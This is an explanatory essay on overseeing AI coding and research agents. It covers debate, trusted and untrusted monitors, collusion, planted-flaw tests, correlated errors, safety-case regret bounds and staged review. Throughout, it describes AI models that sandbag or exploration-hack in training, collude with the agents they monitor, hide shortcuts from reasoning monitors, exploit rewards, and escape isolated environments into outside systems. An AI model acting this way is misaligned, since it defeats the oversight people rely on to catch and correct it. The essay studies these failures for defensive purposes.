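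The paper's title overstates the contrast. Most of the AI judges already knew the facts, so they had little to gain from debate, and the five in the table still finished far ahead of the people when they had no assigned beliefs. The assigned beliefs may also be a poor imitation of human ones. Each model was told to answer from a given point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and it may have struggled to reconcile these instructions. Still, the results show that a company cannot assume a weaker AI judge will benefit from debate just because people do.

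In all these debates, one debater defended the truth because the researchers assigned the positions. An auditor cannot count on that, because the accuser may keep quiet about sabotage.

Adding more judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to those given with more confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. The same method produced no significant gain among copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

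The copies tended to side with the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three that did not have to agree, outvoted copies gave up their answer 25.8% of the time if their assigned belief was true and 17.7% of the time if it was false. Panels of seven that mixed different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using different models.

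## Overseers that may themselves be misaligned

A company that wants to audit its coding model has to choose between a weak overseer, which may miss problems, and a capable one, which may not report them. AI control researchers call the first option trusted monitoring and the second untrusted monitoring.

Suppose the weak model finds 40% of serious flaws and reports all of them, while the capable model finds 90%. The capable model exposes more flaws as long as it reports more than about 44% of those it finds. It would probably report that many ordinary bugs. But if it deliberately withholds the most dangerous flaws, only the weak model can expose them. If the company used both models, it would catch at least 40% of serious flaws whatever the capable model did, provided that sabotage is no harder for the weak model to find than other flaws.

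Shah and colleagues suggest checking that a model is too weak to collude by testing whether it understands its own situation and can reason strategically, since collusion requires both. A misaligned model would have a reason to do badly on these tests, and some models can already underperform on purpose in simple settings. Developers can partly guard against this with further training. In one experiment, researchers trained a capable model to imitate a weaker one, then found that training it on expert demonstrations often restored the hidden ability.

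Shah and colleagues expect models to acquire these general abilities before they can cause particular kinds of severe harm. The strongest model that is weak enough for a company to trust may therefore fall further and further behind the model it has to oversee.

### How much a weaker overseer misses

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games between an overseer and an opponent to estimate how the overseer's chance of winning changes as the opponent's lead in general ability grows. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Under the standard rating formula, a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of these votes.

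| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help identify a hidden player who is eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued for three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

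Models played in both roles, and the researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The researchers fitted lines to estimate how much these ratings rise with general ability. In Backdoor Code, for instance, a higher Arena rating helped the opponent much more than the overseer.

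The success rates in the table are projections from these lines, and they assume that developers close the gap in the number of steps that works best. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, developers trust the stronger model to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the steps' probabilities.

Suppose a game favours overseers by 300 points when both sides have the same general ability, and each Arena point is worth one point in the game. An overseer facing an opponent 400 Arena points ahead is then 100 points behind in the game, and wins 36% of the time. If developers split the gap into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 64% of the time and both succeed 41% of the time. With three steps, all succeed only 38% of the time, because the extra step adds another chance to fail. If the game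 gave overseers no advantage, a single step would be best.

Debate's 51.7% success rate is little better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. This high baseline makes debate look much safer than the other games, where an overseer that acted at random would almost never win. As the gap widens, the projected success rates generally fall, and the rate for debate settles near 50%.

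Stronger models improved more as overseers than as opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. This is encouraging if developers can make their trusted overseers stronger too. In Backdoor Code, the closest of the four games to a code audit, stronger models improved more as opponents than as overseers. Stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked as intended. Working faults written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. Even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the projected 10% depends heavily on the fitted lines and the assumption that they don't level off.

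The opponents in these games misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight, and a real chain might fail in ways that studying each step separately would miss. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a real audit would fail. The overseers were always trying to win, so the experiment did not test an overseer that might prefer to stay silent.

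A more capable overseer may not help if it lacks the relevant evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In one task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit, and the monitor did not flag them, although a word count would have caught the problem. In another task, a stronger monitor caught no more cases than a weaker one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias that training had rewarded.

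### Collusion

A capable overseer only evaluates another model's work, so it has fewer opportunities to cause harm directly than an agent that can change files or send messages. Shah and colleagues think the main remaining risk is collusion, where the overseer deliberately fails to flag the other model's bad behaviour.

To enable harm in this way, the overseer must consistently leave bad behaviour unflagged. Shah and colleagues argue that flagging a given bad behaviour even half the time would probably be enough to train the behaviour away, or to expose the policy after deployment.

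Suppose the coding model attempts sabotage ten times, and the overseer recognises every attempt but reports each with a probability of 50%. The chance that it reports none is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. To have a 50% chance of hiding all ten, the overseer would have to leave each attempt unreported with a probability of about 93%.

This argument is much weaker if a single action can do unacceptable harm. An overseer that reports half of all attempts to steal customer records will let a single attempt through half the time. The overseer also needs to be consistent only about the behaviour it is protecting, so it could still have an excellent record of catching ordinary bugs.

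### Planted failures

If an overseer has to stay silent about a certain behaviour every time it occurs, developers can test for this by planting examples of the behaviour. Shah and colleagues recommend making small changes to real data, so that the overseer cannot distinguish the planted cases from real ones. For the login service, an engineer might take a real change, remove the check for expired sessions and see whether the overseer flags it.

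If the company plants 300 such flaws and the overseer flags every one, the company can be fairly confident that the overseer misses less than 1% of flaws like these under these conditions. An overseer that missed 1% would flag all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Because the overseer has to both find and report each flaw, the test can rule out an overseer that is incompetent at this kind of work and one that routinely conceals such flaws.

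If the overseer misses a planted flaw, the company knows that it cannot rely on the overseer to catch that kind of flaw, but it may not know whether the overseer was unable or unwilling to report it. Further training or a clearer question might show that the overseer could have found the flaw, but even then it may have been careless rather than unwilling.

A perfect score is harder to interpret. It is evidence only about the kinds of failure that developers thought to plant, and only if the overseer would treat real cases the same way. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes say they are being evaluated. An overseer that suspects a test may report a flaw it would otherwise have ignored, and so get the same score as one that always reports what it finds. The overseer and the model it monitors might also coordinate on cases that the tests don't cover, though Shah and colleagues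 think this could be quite hard.

The company could instead try to find out what goals the overseer has. In a 2025 experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without access to the data failed. A developer that uses its own model as the overseer has that data, while a company that rents one usually does not. The model in the experiment also had a hidden objective, whereas a company that finds none in its overseer cannot be sure that none exists.

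### When two overseers miss the same thing

Using a second overseer seems an obvious precaution. If each one misses 10% of dangerous changes and their misses are independent, both miss the same change 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. Now suppose some shared cause silences both of them in 5% of cases, and they behave as before in the other 95%. Together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6%. Out of 1,000 dangerous changes, roughly 60 get past both overseers instead of 10. A third overseer with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to about 5.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 5%.

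The shared cause could be a gap in what the models know, a missing piece of evidence or a goal that they have in common. Researchers have measured the overlap only for ordinary mistakes. They cannot simply count how often two models agree, because two accurate models will often agree by chance. One measure that corrects for this is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

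where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent overseers that are each right 90% of the time should agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. If they actually agree in 91%, k is 0.5, and both miss the same case 5.5% of the time, even though neither has become less accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. Nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's real accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model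 scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. So the overseers best able to understand the coding model's work may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

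A second overseer from another company may still make the same errors as the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Errors in code review may overlap less, because a reviewer can often test a claim instead of predicting an outcome.

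*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors relying on the same evidence tend to fail together, so extra monitors add little unless they check different sources. In the login example, one overseer could read the new code while ordinary software tries to log in with expired sessions. The overseer's goals and any misunderstanding of the code would not affect these tests, but the tests could detect only the failures they cover.

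### The previous generation as judge

A company could also choose its previous flagship model as the overseer, a middle option between a weak trusted model and a new untrusted one. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation, once developers have aligned it, to judge the next, an approach they call bootstrapping. Such a judge might be capable enough to follow most of the new model's work, and if it really is aligned, it will try to judge honestly. Developers will also have seen how it behaves in use.

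In the online discussion of the plan, the sceptical reader expected alignment to get no better from one generation of models to the next, while a co-author thought that a stronger model might help developers find its own faults and correct them in its successor. The reader also cited Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. If developers train a new model to satisfy an old one, the new model may learn to exploit the old one's mistakes.

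The author asked which measure the developers would over-optimise, and regarded the appeal to Goodhart's law as little more than saying that something could go wrong.

Both sides have a point. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment and nobody repairs failures, the chance that five in a row succeed is about 77%. Developers might repair failures along the way, as the author suggested, but they would be relying on the older model to find and report its own bad behaviour. An honest model could do this even if it were imperfect, but a scheming one would have a reason not to. Which side is right therefore depends largely on whether the older model's faults are ordinary errors or hidden goals.

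Shah and colleagues think bootstrapping suits their first line of defence, which tries to produce aligned models, because developers can then expect the judge to do its best. It is harder to apply to the second line, which has to limit harm even if the models are misaligned. Safeguards against a misaligned agent writing security-critical code are very different from safeguards against a misaligned judge that might collude with that agent. A company that audits a model because it doesn't know the model's goals cannot simply assume that it knows the goals of the model's predecessor.

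A good record on earlier models may not show that an overseer is aligned either. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, posted online as *rohin shah on agi safety*, Rohin Shah said that successful alignment of current systems was not much evidence about future ones. Shah was originally worried about models whose arguments are so hard to follow that people have to rely on other AI systems to check them. Shah still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible rather than likely, partly because developers should see many of the underlying problems in advance and be able to work on them.

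Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would rather build a different kind of overseer, called Scientist AI. It would predict what is true without having goals of its own, and developers could use it to check the actions of other models. Introducing an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin notes that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also argue that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter.

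### Two copies of one model

In many forms of debate, the overseer is a copy of the policy instructed to argue against it. The copy can behave differently from the policy. For example, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained attacked nearly all of the policy's solutions. A copy that only has to check a program may also notice an error that it would have made if it had written the program itself.

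However, a copy may judge its own work too leniently even if it has no hidden goals. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions, presenting the same action sometimes in a new conversation and sometimes as something the model had just done. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output. In one test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

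The bias also made the models worse at telling good code from bad. When they rated patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 92% when the models rated code from their previous turn, and to 89% when they wrote and rated the code in the same response. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help.

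The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had just produced the action. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias by itself. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving the code to a fresh copy of the model as outside material, which is how a critic in a debate would normally see it. It should also test its overseers in the same setup it will use in practice. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when models rated fixed examples written by people or other models, so testing on such examples can make a self-checking model look more reliable than it will be in use.

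Starting a fresh conversation does not change the model's learned goals. Giving two copies opposing roles gives them a reason to expose each other if the model mainly learned to win, but not if both copies want the same flaw to stay hidden. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the players in their debate game would truly oppose each other, and that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

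Giving the two copies opposing instructions is therefore not enough to make them independent, so the company can't simply multiply their miss rates. It can at least compare how often a copy reports flaws in its own model's code with how often it does so in other models' code. A lower rate for its own model's code would be a reason to use a different overseer. Equal rates would suggest only that the copy treats ordinary mistakes the same way in both.

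## Training on the results of audits

If an audit shows that a code change lets expired sessions through, the company can reject the change. It can also train on the verdict to make the model less likely to write such code again. Training would also restore the debaters' reward for exposing errors, which an ordinary audit lacks.

Two prominent safety plans give opposite advice on whether to train models on audit results. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute base a safety argument on doing so, while Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend keeping monitoring separate from training.

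### A research agent that keeps training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. A typical task might be working out how an AI that operates a computer should store information it will need again. Such tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, excluding computing time for experiments.

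The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model discusses research with the developers but can't run code, and it would need a similar safety argument of its own.

Developers first train the agent with a protocol such as prover-estimator debate, in which one player splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Training continues after deployment. For every action the agent takes, the players debate a question such as whether it was the right next step, and a model that imitates human judges decides the result. Every k steps, developers update the weights using the same reward function as before.

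Developers check the finished paper more strictly. They train a version of the model to assess the paper until that version stops improving, then hold n debates about the paper and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only 0.8% of false papers would pass seven debates. But if the debaters or the judge can't recognise a certain kind of falsehood, extra debates won't expose it.

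### The four claims

Buhl and colleagues would have to defend four claims to show that this agent is safe.

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

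For the first claim, developers could check that rewards have levelled off. But rewards also level off when small changes no longer help either player, even if a very different strategy would win more often. Proofs that an algorithm can efficiently find the best strategies apply to much simpler games than debate.

For the second claim to hold, debate has to give nearly the same answers as a process that is impractical to run, in which a judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. Those answers also have to be true. But a debater might use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this.

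Commenting on UK AISI's post about the sketch, a reader worried that judges in debates would face kinds of questions they had never considered, which people tend to answer slowly and badly. An author broadly agreed and hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar.

The third claim depends on updating the weights often enough that the agent's behaviour can't change much between updates. Developers may also need evidence that the agent won't disable the training. The fourth claim depends on how much damage the agent can do with the few errors it still makes. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind, mainly because the first claim requires the agent not to hold back in training.

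### Holding back in training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose a debater knows an argument that would expose a flaw, but wants the flaw to stay hidden. If it never makes the argument, training can't reinforce it. The debater's rewards level off, and the developers may conclude that it is debating as well as it can. Researchers call this tactic exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to hold back could resist training on selected tasks, but also that monitors could detect these simple cases.

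Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up much reward. One idea is to keep the prover's weights fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator hasn't found a much better way to beat it, which is some evidence that the prover was already playing well. But the estimator may be holding back too. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which sets a minimum standard the agent should be able to reach.

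This approach only requires developers to show that the agent is pursuing the reward as well as it can. They don't have to define scheming or search for it directly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to guarantee this reliably. The guarantee would also be much less useful if the reward were flawed, because an agent that explores thoroughly may find the flaws.

### The regret bound

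The safety case applies only to low-stakes settings. Christiano, who introduced the term in 2021, measured the stakes by how much value an agent could destroy before developers retrained it. Regret is the total value lost compared with an aligned system. With a perfect reward, continued training can keep the regret within

O(ρk√T).

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. This ρ is unrelated to the ρ that measured the stability of arguments. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

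The product ρk is roughly the most the agent can lose before the next update, and a setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total at stake. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the agent keeps working and training.

But debate doesn't provide a perfect reward. Even an agent that plays very well may make mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, and each mistake can cost up to ρ. Buhl and colleagues add a term for these mistakes:

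O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The table shows both terms for ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, with the constant factor set to 1.

| Decisions (T) | Loss while training catches up (ρk√T) | Loss from remaining errors (ρε′T) | Total loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |

At first, nearly all of the loss comes from the delay in retraining. After 100 million decisions, half of it comes from errors that training doesn't remove. The loss per decision falls toward 0.001 but never below it.

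Both terms are proportional to ρ, so the bound is not reassuring if a single decision could be disastrous, for example by exposing every customer's records.

### From an error rate to a number of errors

Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors the debates will miss, so they assume each missed error does as much harm as a fully hostile agent could do with it. They then ask how many bad actions, Z, the agent would need to take to cause an unacceptable outcome. For example, to get a false research paper past the final check, the agent might have to fake data, run a misleading experiment and hide a bug in its code, all without losing the debates about these actions.

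Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and makes errors at a rate of 0.1%, so that a run contains one error on average. If errors are independent, the number per run follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and the chance of five or more is

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.4%. If sabotage takes at least five bad actions, more than 99% of runs don't contain enough of them. In a high-stakes setting, where one bad action is enough, the chance that a run contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

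These figures depend on what counts as an action, which the UK AISI post doesn't specify. If each of the 1,000 actions consists of 50 commands and the 0.1% error rate applies to each command, a run contains 50 errors on average instead of one.

The 0.4% figure also depends on the errors being independent, but a scheming agent could choose where to make them. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 errors in a million actions. The agent could work perfectly in 800 runs and make five errors in each of the other 200. Its average error rate would be the same, but 20% of runs would contain enough bad actions for sabotage.

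If developers know only that a run contains μ errors on average, they can conclude only that at most a fraction μ/Z of runs contain Z or more errors. To lower this limit from 20% to 0.4%, they would have to reduce the error rate by a factor of 50, from 0.1% to 0.002%. Deliberate errors are also more dangerous individually, because a scheming agent could choose five that support the same false conclusion, which five random mistakes are unlikely to do.

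More retraining wouldn't necessarily remove the deliberate errors, because the agent would make them where the debates fail to catch them. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the datacentre to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model. Isolation can also fail. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that models from several companies attacked real outside systems in 2026.

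Some kinds of sabotage might not involve any individual errors. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes a model that gives reasonable answers but consistently steers researchers away from a promising line of work. A debate about any one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it. Pfau's team was considering training methods that would make a model's choice among equally good answers look random, which would give the model less opportunity to pursue a hidden aim.

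High-stakes settings undermine the third and fourth claims, because developers can't wait for retraining to correct mistakes and even a few errors may be too many. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent carries any out, so that the agent can be trained in response to a bad proposal before any damage is done. They expect this to help with the third claim but only partly with the fourth, since a harmful action might still win its debate.

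### Keeping the monitor out of training

Shah and colleagues want developers to monitor models during training, but generally not to reward or penalise a model based on what the monitor finds. If bad behaviour seems to disappear when developers train against a judge, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to behave badly in ways the judge can't detect. Shah and colleagues recommend using different techniques to train a model and to check the result. For example, developers who plan to examine a model's internal activations after training shouldn't give the training judge the same tools.

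On one view, the purpose of a monitor is to catch the failures that training did not remove. Suppose a coding model writes 100 harmful changes a month and a monitor detects 80 of them. The company then trains the model until the monitor detects none. Even if the model has stopped writing all 80, the 20 that the monitor could not detect remain. If the model has instead learned to disguise 30 of the 80, then 50 remain, and the monitor still detects none.

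*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports runs in which a monitor used in training read almost zero while the models kept exploiting their rewards. Revealing this required a separate check of what the models did.

Developers can weaken a monitor even if they don't use its output as part of the reward. If they compare several versions of a model and release the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they may pick the version that is best at hiding its behaviour. Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be small in practice, and think the safety benefits of looking at the results outweigh it. Choosing among a few versions puts far less pressure on a model to hide its behaviour than training it against the monitor through thousands of weight updates.

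### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

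Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by 26%, as suspicious features did. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have given the following results.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The monitor would have reported a 10% improvement while the real problem got worse and the number of missed cases quadrupled.

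In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the change, though both the pressure and the effect could differ in other models. The run was small, and Google did not use it to produce a released model.

The result is strong evidence against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but weaker evidence against Buhl and colleagues' plan. Suppose debaters show that a code change accepts expired sessions, and an engineer confirms it. A penalty based on this finding applies to the faulty code, so the model can't avoid it by leaving the fault out of its reasoning. It would have to write better code or introduce a fault that the debaters miss. However, if the debaters quote the model's reasoning as evidence, training on their verdicts could teach the model to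 stop writing down reasoning that reveals faults.

The amount of training also matters. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned under light training pressure. Under heavier pressure, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The agent in the safety case would train throughout its deployment, so developers couldn't assume the pressure would stay light.

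### Repairing the training instead

A company can learn from its monitors without using their alarms as rewards. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google states that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It does use their findings to fix faulty training environments. For instance, if a coding model earned rewards by editing its tests, developers could prevent it from editing them.

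Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026. A Claude model exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by filling its answers with warnings and qualifications, which raised its score. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing. A later review found problems in more than 10% of Anthropic's training environments.

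Shah and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which developers investigate possible failures that monitors find and use them to improve the judges and procedures for training. This is less direct than penalising every alarm, and it can remove the cause of the bad behaviour. But the monitor still loses some of its independence. Once the training judge can detect everything the monitor detects, the failures that survive training will mostly be ones that both miss.

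Mowshowitz thinks the pressure that practices like Google's put on models has been too weak to seriously damage the monitoring of their reasoning. But monitoring is getting harder, and Mowshowitz lists indirect pressure from training as one possible cause.

### Which failures each approach handles better

The two approaches are good at catching different failures, as the table shows for the coding model.

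| Failure | Training on debate results | Keeping the monitor separate |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes ordinary mistakes on new kinds of tasks | Corrects the model at the next update | Can reject the bad work, but the model continues to make the mistakes |
| The model often takes shortcuts that debaters can expose | Makes them less common | Detects them, and developers can repair the training that caused them |
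| The model writes faults that debaters consistently miss | Offers no correction and may reward the faults | Can catch them if the monitor uses different evidence |
| The model acts badly once, with severe consequences | Comes too late if the debate follows the action | Can prevent harm if the monitor blocks the action in time |
| The model holds back in training | Fails without an exploration guarantee | Doesn't depend on training having worked, though an AI monitor could collude |

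Training on audit results works best against common, correctable mistakes. New tasks will always bring some of these, and a model that isn't trained further may repeat the same mistake thousands of times before developers release a new version. Results from Kenton and colleagues are mildly encouraging. Their judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer when they trained a critic alongside the policy, though only on mathematics problems.

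An auditor who doesn't know a model's goals worries most about rare, deliberate failures. A separate monitor is more useful against these, because the debates may already have taught the model which faults the debate judge overlooks.

A company could combine the approaches by training on debates about ordinary changes but never on the results of another kind of audit. It might ask security engineers to examine a random sample of changes, including many that won their debates. If the engineers would catch any serious fault in the changes they examined, about 3,000 clean results would be enough to rule out a fault rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. Finding a fault would show that the debates had missed something. The company could use that finding to improve the training, but it would then need a new sample to test whether the improvement had worked.

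## Cost, false alarms and review in practice

Nearly everything a deployed coding model does is harmless, so most of even an accurate monitor's flags will be on harmless actions, and people have time to check only a few of them. Shah and colleagues suggest a staged review that reduces this load. Critique or debate filters the flags from a monitor that is cheap to run, and then a person decides the remaining cases.

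### One million actions

Suppose the company's coding model takes one million actions in a month, and ten of them are harmful. The first monitor has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, so it flags nine of the ten harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A critic or a pair of debaters then examines each flagged action. If this second stage has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it passes on about 8.6 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones.

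| Review | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second stage only, on every action | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
| Both stages | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

Running the second stage on every action would catch about one more harmful action a month, but people would have to review 5,000 false flags instead of 50. At half an hour per case, that is about 2,500 hours of work instead of 30. Computing would also cost $60,000 for a million debates instead of $600 for 10,000, at the estimated 6 cents per debate for the largest Qwen model.

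Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged action is harmful by the stage's recall divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 90 for the first stage and 190 for the second. These factors are large, but the odds start at about 1 in 100,000. If only one of the million actions were harmful, the two stages would still produce 50 false flags, and fewer than 2% of the cases reaching a person would be harmful.

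The combined recall is 85.5%, so if misses are independent, the chance that all ten harmful actions reach a person is about 21%. That person may also make mistakes, such as dismissing a case too quickly after forty false alarms.

### When the stages make related errors

These figures assume that the two stages err independently, so that the second stage is as accurate on flagged actions as on actions in general. This assumption probably underestimates false alarms. The first monitor flagged the 10,000 harmless actions because they looked suspicious, as legitimate changes to the login service can, and many will look suspicious to a critic too. If the second stage's false-alarm rate on them is 5%, a person receives 500 false flags, and only about one in sixty of the cases they receive is real.

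Overseers that tend to miss the same harmful actions are less of a problem in staged review than when both examine every action and either can raise the alarm. In staged review, both stages have to flag a harmful action before a person sees it. If the second stage tends to miss the same actions as the first, it will catch a larger share of those that reach it, and the combined recall could rise from 85.5% towards 90%. But the combined recall can't exceed 90%, because the later stages never see what the first one misses.

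The company should measure the second stage's accuracy on flagged actions and spend some of its budget reviewing actions that the first stage did not flag.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI published an account of its staged system on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the first layer as a set of activation probes, small classifiers meant to detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence.

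Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that, for sensitive work, a final automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. These records are useful because they don't depend on what the agent wrote about its actions. The reviewer and investigator resemble critics more than debaters, since neither has an opponent.

OpenAI sends training runs for its leading models and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the AI reviewer without screening them with probes first. For other activity, it sends the reviewer whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. According to Diario TI, OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

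A random 5% sample works well for catching frequent problems. If the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour that occurs 60 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, compared with 5% if it occurs only once. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

An accurate monitor can also fail because nobody has switched it on. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used monitors for misaligned behaviour elsewhere, but had none running on those tests.

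OpenAI later ran its current monitors on a recording of the agents' behaviour. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle failures OpenAI has not yet seen.

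Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its leading models while it strengthened the isolation. A response this fast can stop a training run that is going wrong, but a model could complete an irreversible action in seconds.

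### A code reviewer that engineers will use

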